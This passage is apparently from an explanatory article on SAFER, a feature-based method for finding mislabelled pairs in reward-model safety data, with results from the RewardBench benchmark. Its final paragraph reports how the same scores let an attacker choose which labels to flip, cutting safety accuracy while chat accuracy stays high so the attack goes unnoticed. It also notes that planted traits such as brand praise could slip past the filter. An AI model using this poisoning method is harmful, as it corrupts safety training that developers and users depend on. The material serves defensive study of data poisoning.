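where K is the average of A + B over all features, which prevents rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the high-contrast features were to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the top rating. Each pair's safety score compares the two responses on those features, adjusted for length. A high score means that the chosen response looks much safer than the rejected one, and a very low score suggests that the label may be the wrong way round.

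To clean the data, they removed the lowest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models on the rest. The table shows accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench after removing 4% of the pairs.

| Reward model | No removal | Random pairs | Pairs chosen by reward margin | Pairs chosen by SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 92.3% | 93.0% | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| 3 billion parameters | 94.9% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 96.5% |

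The gains over removing no pairs are under two points, and varying the number of random pairs removed changed the smaller model's score by almost as much. But SAFER had the highest safety score at every amount tested for both models, so the improvement is probably real. More important here, choosing pairs by reward margin, which also determines the weight in CW-PO, cleaned the data about as well as choosing them at random.

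The experiment used ordinary noisy data, and nobody has tested SAFER on crafted pairs. It would probably catch some false safety labels, including confident ones, if the reward model's features still registered the harm. It would miss a pair in which the safer response also praises a brand, because that pair's safety score would be high. SAFER also discards features that GPT-4o rates as irrelevant to safety. A developer looking for bundled traits should inspect those features, because a planted trait would appear there as a strong contrast between chosen and rejected responses with no good reason for it.

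An attacker can use the same scores to choose which labels to flip. When Shi and colleagues flipped the labels on the highest-scoring 0.5% of pairs, about 500 in all, the smaller reward model's safety accuracy fell from 92.3% to 83.1%. Flipping the top 5% reduced it to 71.8%, while accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at 91.3%, slightly higher than before. When they instead chose the 5% by reward margin, safety accuracy fell less, to 77.7%, but chat accuracy dropped to 57.5%, which a developer would notice immediately. Shi and colleagues warn that their poisoning method could serve as a blueprint for attacks. An attacker would need to be able to change labels and train a similar reward model. In CW-PO, the labels worth changing are those in the seed set.
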